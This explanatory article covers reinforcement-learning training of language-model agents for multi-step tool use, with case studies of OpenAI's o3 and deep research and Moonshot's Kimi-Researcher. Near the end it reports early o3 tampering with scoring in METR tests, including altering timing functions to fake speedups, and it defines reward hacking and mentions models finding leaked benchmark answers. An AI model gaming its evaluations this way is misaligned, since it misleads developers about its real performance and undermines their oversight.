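# How Language Models Are Trained to Use Tools over Many Steps

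## What multi-step tool use is and how a reward for the outcome trains it

A large language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces more tokens, one at a time. On its own, it cannot check this morning's news or rename a file. Tool use gets around this limit. The model writes a request, known as a tool call, in an agreed format, an ordinary program carries out the request, and the result goes back into the text that the model continues. A system that chains many tool calls towards one goal is called an agent. Agents now fix software bugs, research questions on the web and handle customer requests.

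*Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of tool use into three approaches. Around 2022 and 2023, researchers mostly left the model's weights unchanged and explained the tools in the prompt. They then moved to supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate recorded examples of tool use. Since about 2024 they have increasingly used reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes its own attempts at a task and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. How much this training adds to what the underlying model could already do depends on what it rewards, which is easiest to see in a single attempt.

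### One task from start to finish

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a short session in its developer documentation. The user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", where auth.ts is a source file. The program around the model, called the harness, sends the model this request along with general instructions and a list of available tools.

The model has not seen the file yet. It first calls Bash, a tool that runs command-line instructions, with the command `npm test`. The harness runs the command and appends the output to the conversation, showing that three tests fail. Next the model writes two calls to a reading tool, one for auth.ts and one for the test file, and the harness returns the contents of both. The model then writes an edit to auth.ts, which the harness applies to the file on disk, and calls Bash to run the tests again. This time all three pass. The model's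 last output is plain text telling the user that the bug is fixed. The harness stops because this output contains no tool call.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by the OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), shows the data exchanged in the same cycle. The model's tool call is a short structured record containing the tool's name, its arguments (for a shell command, the command itself and the folder to run it in) and an identifying number. The harness runs the command and adds a second record with the same number and the output. It then sends the entire conversation back to the model, with the new text at the end, for the model to continue. As Lambert puts it in *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents*, "The model's only power is emitting tokens". The model keeps no connection to the computer open between calls.

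Every call and result stays in the conversation, so the text grows with each step. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of calls before it answers and exhaust the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can handle at once. Harnesses deal with this through compaction, which replaces older history with a summary. Anthropic warns that compaction may lose specific instructions from early in a session. Because such details of the harness affect how well an agent does, Lambert treats benchmark scores as belonging to a model and a harness together.

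### The parts of an environment

To train a model on such sessions, developers build an environment, a version of the situation that they can run thousands of times and score without a human. It has four parts. The task is the instruction, here the request to fix the tests. The tools are the actions the model can take, here running commands, reading files and editing files. The state is whatever the tools act on, such as the files on the disk and the running processes. The verifier checks a finished attempt and assigns a reward. For example, it can be a test suite that gives 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails.

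This kind of training differs most clearly from chatbot training in its state. Wolfe, in *Agentic RL*, describes a joint state made up of the text in front of the model and an outside world that the model's actions change. The model sees only the part of that world that commands print. If an edit silently breaks another module, the break does not show up in the conversation until a later command exposes it.

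Environments differ in how much state they have. *Search-R1* (2025) trained small models to answer factual questions with a search engine over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and its verifier compared the final answer with the correct string. Searching Wikipedia does not alter it, so one copy can serve every attempt. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2026) used 8,770 command-line tasks for training. In each attempt, the model could create, change or delete files over as many as 16 turns, where a turn is one output from the model and the results that come back. Unit tests decided the reward at the end.

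With tasks like these, each attempt needs its own sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine, because otherwise one attempt could delete a file that another is about to read. Wolfe quotes a project that started 512 containers in parallel in every round of training, which eventually crashed the software that managed them. The verifier creates a different problem. It rewards anything that passes its check, so a model can get a high score without doing the intended task, which is called reward hacking.

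A benchmark has the same four parts, but developers use it to measure a model and keep it out of training. Four of them come up constantly in work on agents:

- The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests whether a model picks the right tool and fills in the right arguments, and its later versions add conversations over several turns in which a function or a parameter may be missing.
- The tau-bench family puts the model in the role of a customer service agent that must follow a company's rules while it talks to a simulated user and changes records through tools.
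- SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, which human reviewers screened, and it scores the agent's code change by running the project's tests.
- Terminal-Bench gives an agent a command line inside a container and a practical job to finish there, and runs tests on the result.

### Why long chains are hard

If each step of a task succeeds independently with probability $p$, and a single failure ruins the attempt, the chance of finishing $N$ steps is $p^N$. At 95% per step, a 20-step task succeeds about 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 82% of the time, but the chance of success drops below one half at 69 steps. To finish 100-step tasks nine times out of ten, an agent would need a success rate of about 99.9% per step.

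This calculation leaves out recovery from errors. In the auth.ts session, a wrong first edit would have caused a test to fail, and the model could have tried again. If an agent errs on 5% of its steps but catches and repairs four in five of those errors, only 1% of its steps do lasting damage. Its chance of success over 20 steps then rises from 36% to 82%, ignoring the extra steps that repairs take. Recovery seems to matter in practice too. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, attributes the growth in that length mainly to better reliability and error recovery.

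The formula also assumes that steps succeed or fail independently, and the evidence for this is mixed. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared the formula with 23,392 attempts by ten models. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of short tasks, which predicts about 33% on tasks four times as long, but it solved only 22.2% of those. The paper's explanation is that agents tend to persist in an error once they have made one. However, the formula underestimated the average across all ten models. They solved 76.3% of short tasks, which predicts about 34% on the long ones, but they solved 50.5%.

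Studies of what happens within single trajectories (the full records of attempts) report more discouraging results. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long trajectories to 0.44 in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered after a first error. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, but in most of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. Because the sample included only failed runs, the study doesn't measure how often agents recover in runs that succeed.

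The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the simple model for agents in 2025. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* explains that if a task is a chain of equal subtasks, each with the same chance of ending the attempt, the success rate falls exponentially with task length. Ord abandoned the model in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data and found that the risk of failure per unit of task length goes down as a task proceeds, for every model in the data. Very long tasks therefore go better than the simple model predicts, and very short ones go worse. This need not contradict the falling accuracy inside trajectories, because tasks vary in difficulty and the attempts that last longest may simply be those at easier tasks. Either way, 36% is a reasonable first guess for an agent that gets each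 step right 95% of the time and never notices its mistakes. The interesting question is whether training can produce an agent that notices them.

### Two objectives

Write a trajectory as $\tau = (x, a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, \dots)$, where $x$ is the task, each $a$ is a stretch of text from the model (reasoning and tool calls) and each $o$ is an observation, meaning the text that a tool returned. SFT needs a collection of good trajectories, which usually come from human experts or a stronger model. It minimises the following loss, which Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, give as the standard form:

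$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i})$$

Here $y_i$ is the token at position $i$, $y_{<i}$ is everything before it, $\theta$ denotes the model's weights, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of positions the demonstrator wrote. If the model gives the recorded next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the sum, compared with only 0.11 at a probability of 0.9. Training adjusts the weights until the model gives the demonstrator's choices high probability.

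RL needs no demonstrations, only environments with verifiers. Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement*, state the objective compactly:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mathcal{D}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, E)}\left[R(\tau)\right]$$

For each task $q$ drawn from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, the current model $\pi_\theta$ makes an attempt in the environment $E$, and the outcome reward $R$ scores the finished trajectory. Training maximises the average score. The formula doesn't specify how the model should complete the task, so an attempt that reads every file in the project earns the same reward as one that goes straight to the bug, if both pass the tests.

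A test suite is not differentiable, so the training algorithm works from samples. It collects attempts, gives each a positive or negative weight according to its reward, and raises or lowers the probabilities of the tokens in each attempt in proportion to that weight. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) writes SFT and RL as the same sum over tokens, where every token has a weight of 1 in SFT and a weight that comes from the reward in RL. SFT also trains the model on someone else's trajectories, while RL uses the model's own, including its mistakes, so the model gets practice in the situations those mistakes create.

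*Search-R1* gives an early measurement of what the second objective can add. The small open model Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.304 across seven question-answering datasets when given search results without further training. It averaged 0.276 after RL without a search engine, and 0.431 after RL with a search engine in the training loop.

### Why tool output stays out of the loss

In the auth.ts session, the list of failures came from the test runner and the file contents came from the disk. Text like this, which the model didn't write, can make up a large share of a trajectory. It was about 45% of the tokens in the 50,000 trajectories that Zhang and colleagues used for SFT. Developers usually mask it with a list of zeros and ones that marks which tokens the model wrote, so that only those tokens count towards the loss. The masked tokens stay in the model's context, since its next action depends on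 them.

The reason is clearest in RL. Without the mask, a successful attempt would make the model more likely to produce the test log it received, and a failed attempt would make it less likely to, although the model chose none of the words in that log. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to RL in practice, calls the result "nonsense gradients dressed up as learning". It advises engineers to build the mask piece by piece as the trajectory grows, and to have the code check it. *ReToolSQL* (2026), on training models to query databases, says that an unmasked model would learn to recite rows from its training databases instead of learning how to inspect a new one. *Search-R1* trained the same model both ways, and it scored 0.431 with the mask and 0.343 without it.

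Two groups have since argued that masking discards useful information. Shrivastava and colleagues kept the mask for the reward-driven part of the loss but added a separate term, with a weight of 0.05, that trains the model to predict what the terminal will print. This term does not depend on the reward, so it never treats the terminal's words as good or bad choices, and a failed attempt can still teach the model what its commands do. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the success rate of a single attempt rose from 2.70% to 5.17% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 5.17% to 10.79% for a 14-billion-parameter model. For a model that had already learned from expert demonstrations, the rate barely changed, from 7.64% to 7.87%. When the weight was 0.2, some runs collapsed into commands whose output was easy to predict and useless.

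Zhang and colleagues unmasked the observations only during SFT, then ran ordinary RL. Their 4-billion-parameter model improved from 5.6% to 7.2% on single attempts. Their 8-billion-parameter model fell from 12.3% to 11.0% on single attempts but solved more tasks at least once in 16 tries. Both results fit the view that predicting consequences helps a model explore. They don't justify letting the reward act on tool output, the mistake that the mask prevents.

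### GRPO, with numbers

The RL objective leaves open how to turn rewards into weights. A reward of 1 means little by itself: on an easy task it is routine, and on a hard one it is a rare success worth learning from. An older algorithm, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect, and compares the actual reward with the estimate. The critic is typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the critic and lets the model attempt the same task several times. The weight, or advantage, of attempt $i$ in a group of $G$ is

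$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Say the model tries the auth.ts task eight times and two attempts pass the tests. The rewards are two ones and six zeros. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each success gets an advantage of $0.75 / 0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each failure gets $-0.25 / 0.433 \approx -0.58$. The two successes push up with a total of 3.46 and the six failures push down with the same total. (Some code divides by $G - 1$ when it computes the standard deviation, which gives +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on this convention.)

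For rewards of 0 and 1, the advantages depend only on the fraction $q$ of attempts that succeed, as *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) notes. They work out to $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$ for a success and $-\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$ for a failure:

| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure | Sum of absolute advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 5.29 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 6.93 |
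| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 8.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 5.29 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

When all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations keep the denominator slightly positive to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is therefore zero, and the model learns nothing from the eight attempts. The same happens when all eight succeed. *RODS* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) finds the strongest signal on tasks that the model solves about half the time, and a fixed set of tasks runs out of these as the model improves.

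Hard agent tasks fall at the low-success end of this table. A model that solves a task 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts in about two-thirds of groups. In experiments by Shrivastava and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter model often solved the task in fewer than 15% of its attempts. Developers therefore have reason to care about the model that RL starts from, because an outcome reward can't train a model without some successes to compare with the failures.

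The advantages then enter the update. In the version that Shrivastava and colleagues use, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{A}_i} m_{i,t}, \qquad m_{i,t} = \min\left(\hat{A}_i\,\rho_{i,t},\; \hat{A}_i\,c(\rho_{i,t})\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens that the model wrote in the whole group, $\mathcal{A}_i$ holds their positions in attempt $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model made the attempt. The function $c$ clips this ratio: it leaves a value between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$ alone and replaces any other value with the nearer of those two limits. The clipping limits how far one batch of attempts can move the model. Take $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a token that had a probability of 0.30. In a successful attempt the loss rewards raising that probability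 as far as 0.36, and in a failed one it rewards lowering it as far as 0.24. Past those points the token has no further effect until the model makes new attempts. Many versions also add a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

### The same credit for every token

In this formula, every token the model writes in an attempt gets the same advantage. In the example, that is +1.73 for a successful attempt, which applies to the edit that fixed the bug and also to a pointless look at an unrelated file. Everything in a failed attempt gets −0.58, even if the model found the right line and then mistyped the repair. Working out which steps led to the result is the credit assignment problem. Hu and colleagues list it among the open problems of the field, and Lambert describes a single reward for a trajectory of 100,000 to a million tokens.

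GRPO still works because the errors partly cancel. Reading the failing test before editing probably occurs more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, so training over many groups makes it more likely, while a harmless detour is reinforced about as often as it is discouraged. This averaging requires many attempts, and long attempts take a lot of compute. It also doesn't correct habits that accompany success without causing it, such as making unnecessary tool calls, which an outcome reward doesn't penalise. Chen and colleagues tracked questions that a 4-billion-parameter model answered correctly early in GRPO training with at most two searches. Late in training, the model made many more searches on the same questions and got some of them wrong because of noisy search results.

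One remedy is to add process rewards, which score single steps or turns. Another is to bring back the critic. Wolfe reports that the developers of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, switched from GRPO to PPO for long tasks so that a critic could estimate a separate advantage for each token. They also switched because compaction was cutting long attempts into varying numbers of pieces, which made comparisons within a group awkward. GRPO remains the most common choice in research on agents, according to Chen and colleagues.

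### The order of the stages

RL comes late in the making of a model. The usual sequence is:

1. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text and code.
2. Mid-training continues this prediction on selected data, which now often includes agent trajectories.
3. SFT has the model imitate good trajectories, from which it learns the format of tool calls and which tool suits which job.
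4. RL lets the model attempt tasks in environments and reinforces the attempts that the verifier rewards.
5. Distillation trains one model to reproduce the behaviour of others, often specialists that came out of separate RL runs.

Developers skip or repeat stages. Wolfe describes a project called ToRL that went straight from a pretrained model to RL with a code interpreter. Because the stages build on one another, a finished model's score cannot show which stage produced the skill. Finding out requires training the same model with and without a stage. Shrivastava and colleagues did this on a small scale with Qwen3-8B. On 100 held-out tasks of the kind it trained on, GRPO alone raised the model's score from 34.2% to 54.9%, while SFT alone, on about 15,000 expert demonstrations, raised it only to 38.5%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which neither stage had trained on, SFT alone scored higher than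 GRPO alone (5.62% versus 2.70%), and SFT followed by GRPO reached 7.64%.

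## OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi-Researcher: tool use as a stated training goal

Outsiders can rarely run the kind of comparison that Shrivastava and colleagues ran on Qwen3-8B, because they have no access to a commercial model's earlier versions. They depend on what the developer publishes. In 2025, OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot AI both wrote that they had used RL to train models to use tools. Outsiders could not have inferred this from the models' behaviour alone, because language models had been using tools for several years and had learned to do so in other ways.

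### Tool use before RL took over

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) describes how a team at OpenAI gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser. A model with only ordinary pretraining could not use the browser because it did not know the format of the commands. The team recorded about 6,000 sessions in which people searched, clicked, scrolled and quoted passages to answer a question, and used SFT to train the model to imitate what they did. The team also had people choose the better of two answers about 21,500 times, and trained a reward model to predict those choices.

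WebGPT trained one version of its model with RL, using the reward model's score at the end of each browsing session as the reward. People preferred this version's answers to those of the imitation-only model 58% of the time. A simpler method without RL did better. The imitation-only model answered each question 64 times, and WebGPT used the answer that the reward model scored highest. People preferred these answers to the imitation-only model's single answers 68% of the time, and to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time.

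A year later, in *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) got a model to use tools without changing its weights. They gave PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, a prompt containing one to six worked examples. Each example alternated between written thoughts, actions and the results of those actions. The prompted model beat imitation and RL systems by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld, a text-based game, and by 10 points on WebShop, a simulated online shop, although those systems had trained on 1,000 to 100,000 tasks.

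ReAct was much worse at recovering when it got stuck. Yao and colleagues checked a sample of its failures on multi-step questions by hand and classed 47% as reasoning errors, which included repeating the same thoughts and actions in a loop. Another 23% followed searches that returned nothing useful. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced the method's success to how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the task, and found that changes as small as using a synonym could hurt its performance. Smaller models also did badly with the prompt alone, but after SFT on 3,000 successful trajectories, an 8-billion-parameter PaLM outperformed every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter version.

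Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, had a model label its own training data. They showed GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a few examples of each tool and asked it to insert calls into ordinary text. In the sentence "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test", for instance, it could insert a calculator call for 400 / 1400 just before the percentage. They ran each call and kept it only if

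$$\min(L_{\text{no call}},\, L_{\text{call only}}) - L_{\text{call and result}} \ge \tau$$

where each $L$ is the model's prediction loss on the next few tokens and $\tau$ is a threshold. The minimum stops a call from getting credit for a hint contained in its own wording. With $\tau = 1$, the result has to make the following tokens about 2.7 times as probable, on a weighted geometric average. Schick and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-J on the text with the surviving calls. It outperformed the much larger GPT-3 at completing short factual statements, largely by asking a question-answering system, which it did in 98.1% of cases.

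A model can therefore call tools without having had any outcome RL. The early results covered a narrow range, though. Schick and colleagues allowed at most one call per input, to keep the model from calling tools in an endless loop. ReAct's successful attempts at multi-step questions almost always took fewer than seven steps. WebGPT could take up to 100 browsing actions, but it had been trained on human demonstrations of browsing.

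### OpenAI's statements about deep research and o3

OpenAI launched deep research in February 2025 as a ChatGPT feature that browses the web for 5 to 30 minutes and returns a report with citations. According to Inference by Sequoia's *How OpenAI Built its Groundbreaking Deep Research Product ft. Isa Fulford*, OpenAI's team had seen training on mathematics, science and coding carry over to other fields, and wondered what would happen if it trained a model directly on everyday tasks. The team started with browsing partly because an agent that only reads raises fewer safety concerns than one that acts.

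OpenAI writes in *Introducing deep research* (2025) that it used "end-to-end reinforcement learning on hard browsing and reasoning tasks", and that the model learned through this training to plan a search, backtrack and react to what it found. End-to-end means that the model decides every step. In the more common design at the time, a programmer laid out the sequence of operations and called a model at certain points. Josh Tobin, who co-led the product, had built agents of this programmer-designed kind at a start-up. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI's Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, he says they failed quickly in real use because it was so hard to anticipate every situation, and he sums up end-to-end training as "you get what you optimize for".

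OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) gives the most concrete account of the reward. The company built new browsing datasets for this training. Some tasks had a known answer, while more open-ended ones came with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response. A reasoning model graded each response against the answer or the rubric. OpenAI says the deep research model learned its core skills, even clicking and scrolling, from RL on these tasks.

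Deep research scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of more than 3,000 expert-level questions in over 100 subjects. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o1 had scored 9.1%. Deep research ran on an early version of o3, a stronger model than o1, and had a browser and Python during the exam, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the browsing training.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, together with the smaller o4-mini. In the announcement, OpenAI (2025) wrote, "We also trained both models to use tools through reinforcement learning". The training covered when to use a tool as well as how. In OpenAI's example, a user asks how summer energy use in California will compare with last year's. The model can search for utility data, write Python code to build a forecast, graph and explain the result, and search again if the first search results fall short. OpenAI also says that it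 increased training compute by another factor of ten while developing o3 and still saw gains.

In the system card published the same day, OpenAI (2025) adds that the models call tools in the middle of their reasoning, for example to crop an image. OpenAI describes the training only in very general terms, mentioning large-scale RL on chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers) and data from the public internet, partner companies, users and human trainers. It does not describe the environments, the reward or the algorithm, and it gives no scores for a version of o3 without the tool training.

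In July 2025 OpenAI merged deep research with Operator, an agent that clicks and types in a graphical browser, to make ChatGPT agent. In the Sequoia Capital interview *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, team member Edward Sun says the developers put all the tools on one virtual machine, gave the model hard tasks that required them, and rewarded it for finishing "efficiently and correctly". According to his colleague Casey Chu, training used perhaps thousands of virtual machines, and attempts on live websites ran into outages and capacity limits.

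OpenAI's 2026 statements are broader. In September the company announced GPT-6 Astra, which it calls state-of-the-art on computer use, browsing and software engineering. In the announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". In the system card, it says its alignment work extended from the make-up of the pretraining data to the grading during RL. OpenAI also said this was its first model for which other models played a significant part in supervising the training, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

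These statements confirm that RL is still part of the method. They don't identify the agent tasks or separate RL's contribution from that of the other two bets. Comparing Astra with its predecessor wouldn't separate them either. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a document for EU regulators, says that Astra is not a fine-tuned version of an earlier model, so the two models may differ in pretraining as well as in RL.

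### How Moonshot trained Kimi-Researcher

Moonshot published a fuller description of Kimi-Researcher, a search agent it introduced in June 2025. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) lists the agent's three tools: a search engine that handles queries in parallel, a text-based browser and a tool that runs code. At each step the model writes reasoning and then either calls a tool or ends the attempt. On average it takes 23 reasoning steps and explores more than 200 web addresses per task.

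Moonshot needed a large supply of questions with reliable answers, and says it generated and checked most of them automatically. For one group of tasks, the developers wrote prompts so that answering without a particular tool was impossible or much less efficient. The other group required heavy reasoning. ThakiCloud's *Complete Analysis of Moonshot AI Kimi-Researcher*, a third-party summary, lists mathematics and coding problems in this group, along with searches that take several rounds of finding and comparing sources. Moonshot then filtered out ambiguous or incorrect questions and had a model attempt questions repeatedly to identify trivial ones.

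Moonshot trained Kimi-Researcher mainly with REINFORCE, a much older and simpler relative of GRPO. In its plain form, REINFORCE weights the actions in an attempt by the reward that attempt earned, without clipping or comparison with a group of other attempts. The reward depended on the outcome. A separate overview by Moonshot AI also lists a format reward, which penalises invalid tool calls.

Moonshot made one important change to the outcome reward. In a correct trajectory of $T$ steps, step $i$ receives

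$$r_i = r \times \gamma^{T-i}$$

where $r$ is the outcome reward and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. The last step always gets the full reward, and each earlier step gets a little less than the one after it. Take $\gamma = 0.95$ as an illustration. The opening search of a successful 10-step attempt then earns 0.63 of the reward, and the opening search of a successful 23-step attempt earns only 0.32. If both openings lead to correct answers, training favours the one that leads there sooner. This partly addresses the drift towards needless searches that Chen and colleagues observed.

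REINFORCE can be unstable, and ThakiCloud describes two precautions that Moonshot took. The developers switched off the software that normally forces a model's output into valid tool-call syntax, so that every token in the training data was sampled from the model's own probabilities. They also discarded some failed attempts, because too many can cause entropy collapse, where a model's attempts become so alike that it stops exploring.

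Long searches also fill the context window quickly with web pages. Moonshot says a simple agent can overflow it within 10 rounds of search. Its context manager keeps important information and discards documents the model no longer needs, which lets a single attempt run for more than 50 rounds. In an early experiment, a model trained with the context manager used 30% more rounds and performed better.

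### What the rise from 8.6% to 26.9% measures

The model scored 8.6% on HLE before this training and 26.9% afterwards. With four tries at each question, the trained model got 40.17% right at least once. Moonshot attributes the rise "almost entirely" to end-to-end RL. This is much better evidence than OpenAI's comparison of deep research with o1, because Moonshot compares the same underlying model before and after training.

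Moonshot's reported gain leaves some doubt about how much the model learned. Moonshot gives 8.6% as the initial score but doesn't say whether the model had search and code tools for that test. If it didn't, part of the rise comes from having the tools. The Search-R1 experiment used an untrained model with search results as a baseline, and the same baseline would be useful here. Even a comparison with the same tools before and after training can't show whether RL adds an ability or draws out one the model already had. The two trainings of DeepSeek V4's base model address that question more directly.

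When OpenAI tested o3 on the exam with browsing, the model sometimes found the exact answers online. OpenAI blocked some websites, had another model read each attempt, and marked suspicious attempts as wrong. An agent trained to find things on the web will presumably also get better at finding leaked answers, so a score on a public exam with browsing is hard to interpret without such checks.

Other agents soon passed Kimi-Researcher's score. *SFR-DeepResearch*, from September 2025, describes an RL-trained agent that reached 28.7%. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking then reached 44.9% with tools, according to the company's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking*. Moonshot has since moved on to the much larger Kimi K3.

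*Unlocking Long-Horizon Agentic Search with Large-Scale End-to-End RL* (Gao et al., 2026) reports that its search agent, ASearcher, outperforms both Kimi-Researcher and OpenAI's deep research on several benchmarks, but this result depended on additions made after training. With basic search tools, ASearcher scored 51.1% on the search benchmark xbench, below the 69% Moonshot had reported for Kimi-Researcher. It reached 75.0% only with a summarising tool that ran on a different model and an answer combined from 16 parallel attempts.

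### Environments for sale

There is now a market for places where agents can practise using tools, which developers would have little reason to pay for if they wanted tool use to appear by itself. In July 2026 the start-up Bespoke Labs announced that it had raised $40 million to build simulated companies for agents to train in, with codebases, server logs, support tickets, email and Slack threads. Dina (2026) reports in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* that the backers include people who work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, as well as Google DeepMind's Jeff Dean.

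Scale AI, which has long sold training data, says that nearly half of its new data training projects now involve RL environments. It describes work with "leading model developers" on tool use, computer use and coding. Its environments reset to a known state before each attempt, and their verifiers check for changes in the simulated system, such as an updated record, instead of relying on the agent's account of what it did.

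A vendor has an interest in making its market look busy, and neither figure shows how much any AI laboratory spends. For Anthropic and Google, the Bespoke Labs investment is only a hint, since employees can put their own money into a start-up without their employer buying anything from it. Still, deliberate training explains the money and the developers' descriptions much better than the idea that tool use is a by-product of larger models.

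### Which habits did anyone ask for?

OpenAI and Moonshot clearly set out to train models that use tools, and other developers state the same goal. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), for instance, describes placing a model in an environment with several tools and rewarding it for reports that satisfy a rubric. Developers may not have aimed for the habits that make these agents look competent, such as planning a search, persisting when it fails and checking one source against another, since rewarding correct answers can be enough to produce them.

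In the Sequoia Capital interview, Chu describes roughly this approach for ChatGPT agent. The developers give the model its tools, "lock it in the room" and let it experiment, without telling it when to use which tool. Moonshot lists several abilities as emergent. According to ThakiCloud, Kimi-Researcher resolves conflicts between sources by forming and revising hypotheses, and it runs extra searches to confirm an answer even when a question looks easy.

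An outcome reward can produce such habits in the same way that GRPO's averaging reinforces reading a failing test before editing. If attempts that check a second source end in correct answers more often, training makes checking more likely, and nobody has to define "checking" for the verifier. In OpenAI's data, deep research passed more tasks when it could make more tool calls, which suggests that training rewards persistence in the same way. Kimi-Researcher is stronger evidence, because it averages 23 steps even though its reward favours shorter successful attempts, so a bonus for length can't explain its persistence.

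Moonshot did choose the tasks, however. It discarded trivial questions and wrote others that the model could hardly answer without tools. If ThakiCloud is right that some questions required the model to weigh the reliability of several sources, then the tasks came close to requiring cross-checking, and the developers had a good idea that training would encourage it. It is fair to call the habit "emergent" in the sense that the reward doesn't mention cross-checking, but misleading to suggest that it surprised the developers.

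Isa Fulford, who led deep research with Tobin, attributes much of its analytical ability to o3, the underlying model. OpenAI says its reasoning models generally learn to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes, so some of the backtracking may have carried over to browsing from training on mathematics. Even PaLM-540B made and revised plans when given a few human examples to follow. To measure how much the browsing training added, a developer would have to compare how often the model backtracks or cross-checks before and after that training, on the same questions and with the same tools, rather than rely on a few impressive trajectories from the finished model.

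The developers clearly intended some of these habits. Deep research asks the user questions before it starts, and Fulford says this was intentional because people rarely put everything relevant into their first message. OpenAI also tried to ensure during training that citations were correct. Both companies rewarded efficiency, OpenAI in ChatGPT agent and Moonshot through $\gamma$.

Newer research agents carry this further. *AREX* (2026) keeps the correct final answer as the main objective but adds a small bonus for steps that annotators or software have marked as decisive. *Long-MDR* (2026) targets persistence itself. A judging model gives each answer a score $a$ between 0 and 1, and the reward is

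$$r = \max(0,\; a + b - p)$$

where $b$ is a bonus for completing the task and $p$ is a sum of penalties for bad behaviour. One of the penalties applies to unsuccessful attempts that stop after very few tool calls. It has less force than it might seem to have. An attempt with no correct content and no bonus gets 0 whether it gave up at once or searched for an hour, so the penalty can only matter to attempts that earned something. A model that calls more than one tool in a single round also gets 0, however good its answer. A developer who observed persistence or one-at-a-time tool calls in this agent could hardly call them accidental.

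At least one developer directly asked for citations, clarifying questions and the use of fewer steps. Choosing between tools, planning and cross-checking seem more to result from rewarding success on tasks that require them, building on what the underlying model could already do. Persistence can develop either way, and we can tell which only from the details of the reward.

o3 sometimes tried to cheat in tests, which was clearly not a training goal. METR tested early versions of the model, and OpenAI's system card reports that they tried to get a high score by cheating in roughly 1% of all attempts. One task was to make a program for graphics chips run faster. In 5 of 24 runs, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring, for example by altering the timing functions so that they recorded an implausibly short run. The tests do not establish whether o3 learned this from its RL on tools, but an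 outcome reward with a flawed verifier would reinforce cheating just as it reinforces cross-checking.

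## KAT-Coder and INTELLECT-3: software tasks graded by tests

Moonshot had to generate questions for Kimi-Researcher and check that each had a reliable answer. In software, programmers have already done much of that work. When a project on the code-sharing site GitHub accepts a bug fix that comes with new tests, the bug can serve as a task, the fix as a reference solution, and the tests as a way to grade other solutions. The Chinese short-video company Kuaishou trained its KAT-Coder models on tasks of this kind, and the start-up Prime Intellect trained its open model INTELLECT-3 partly on such tasks.

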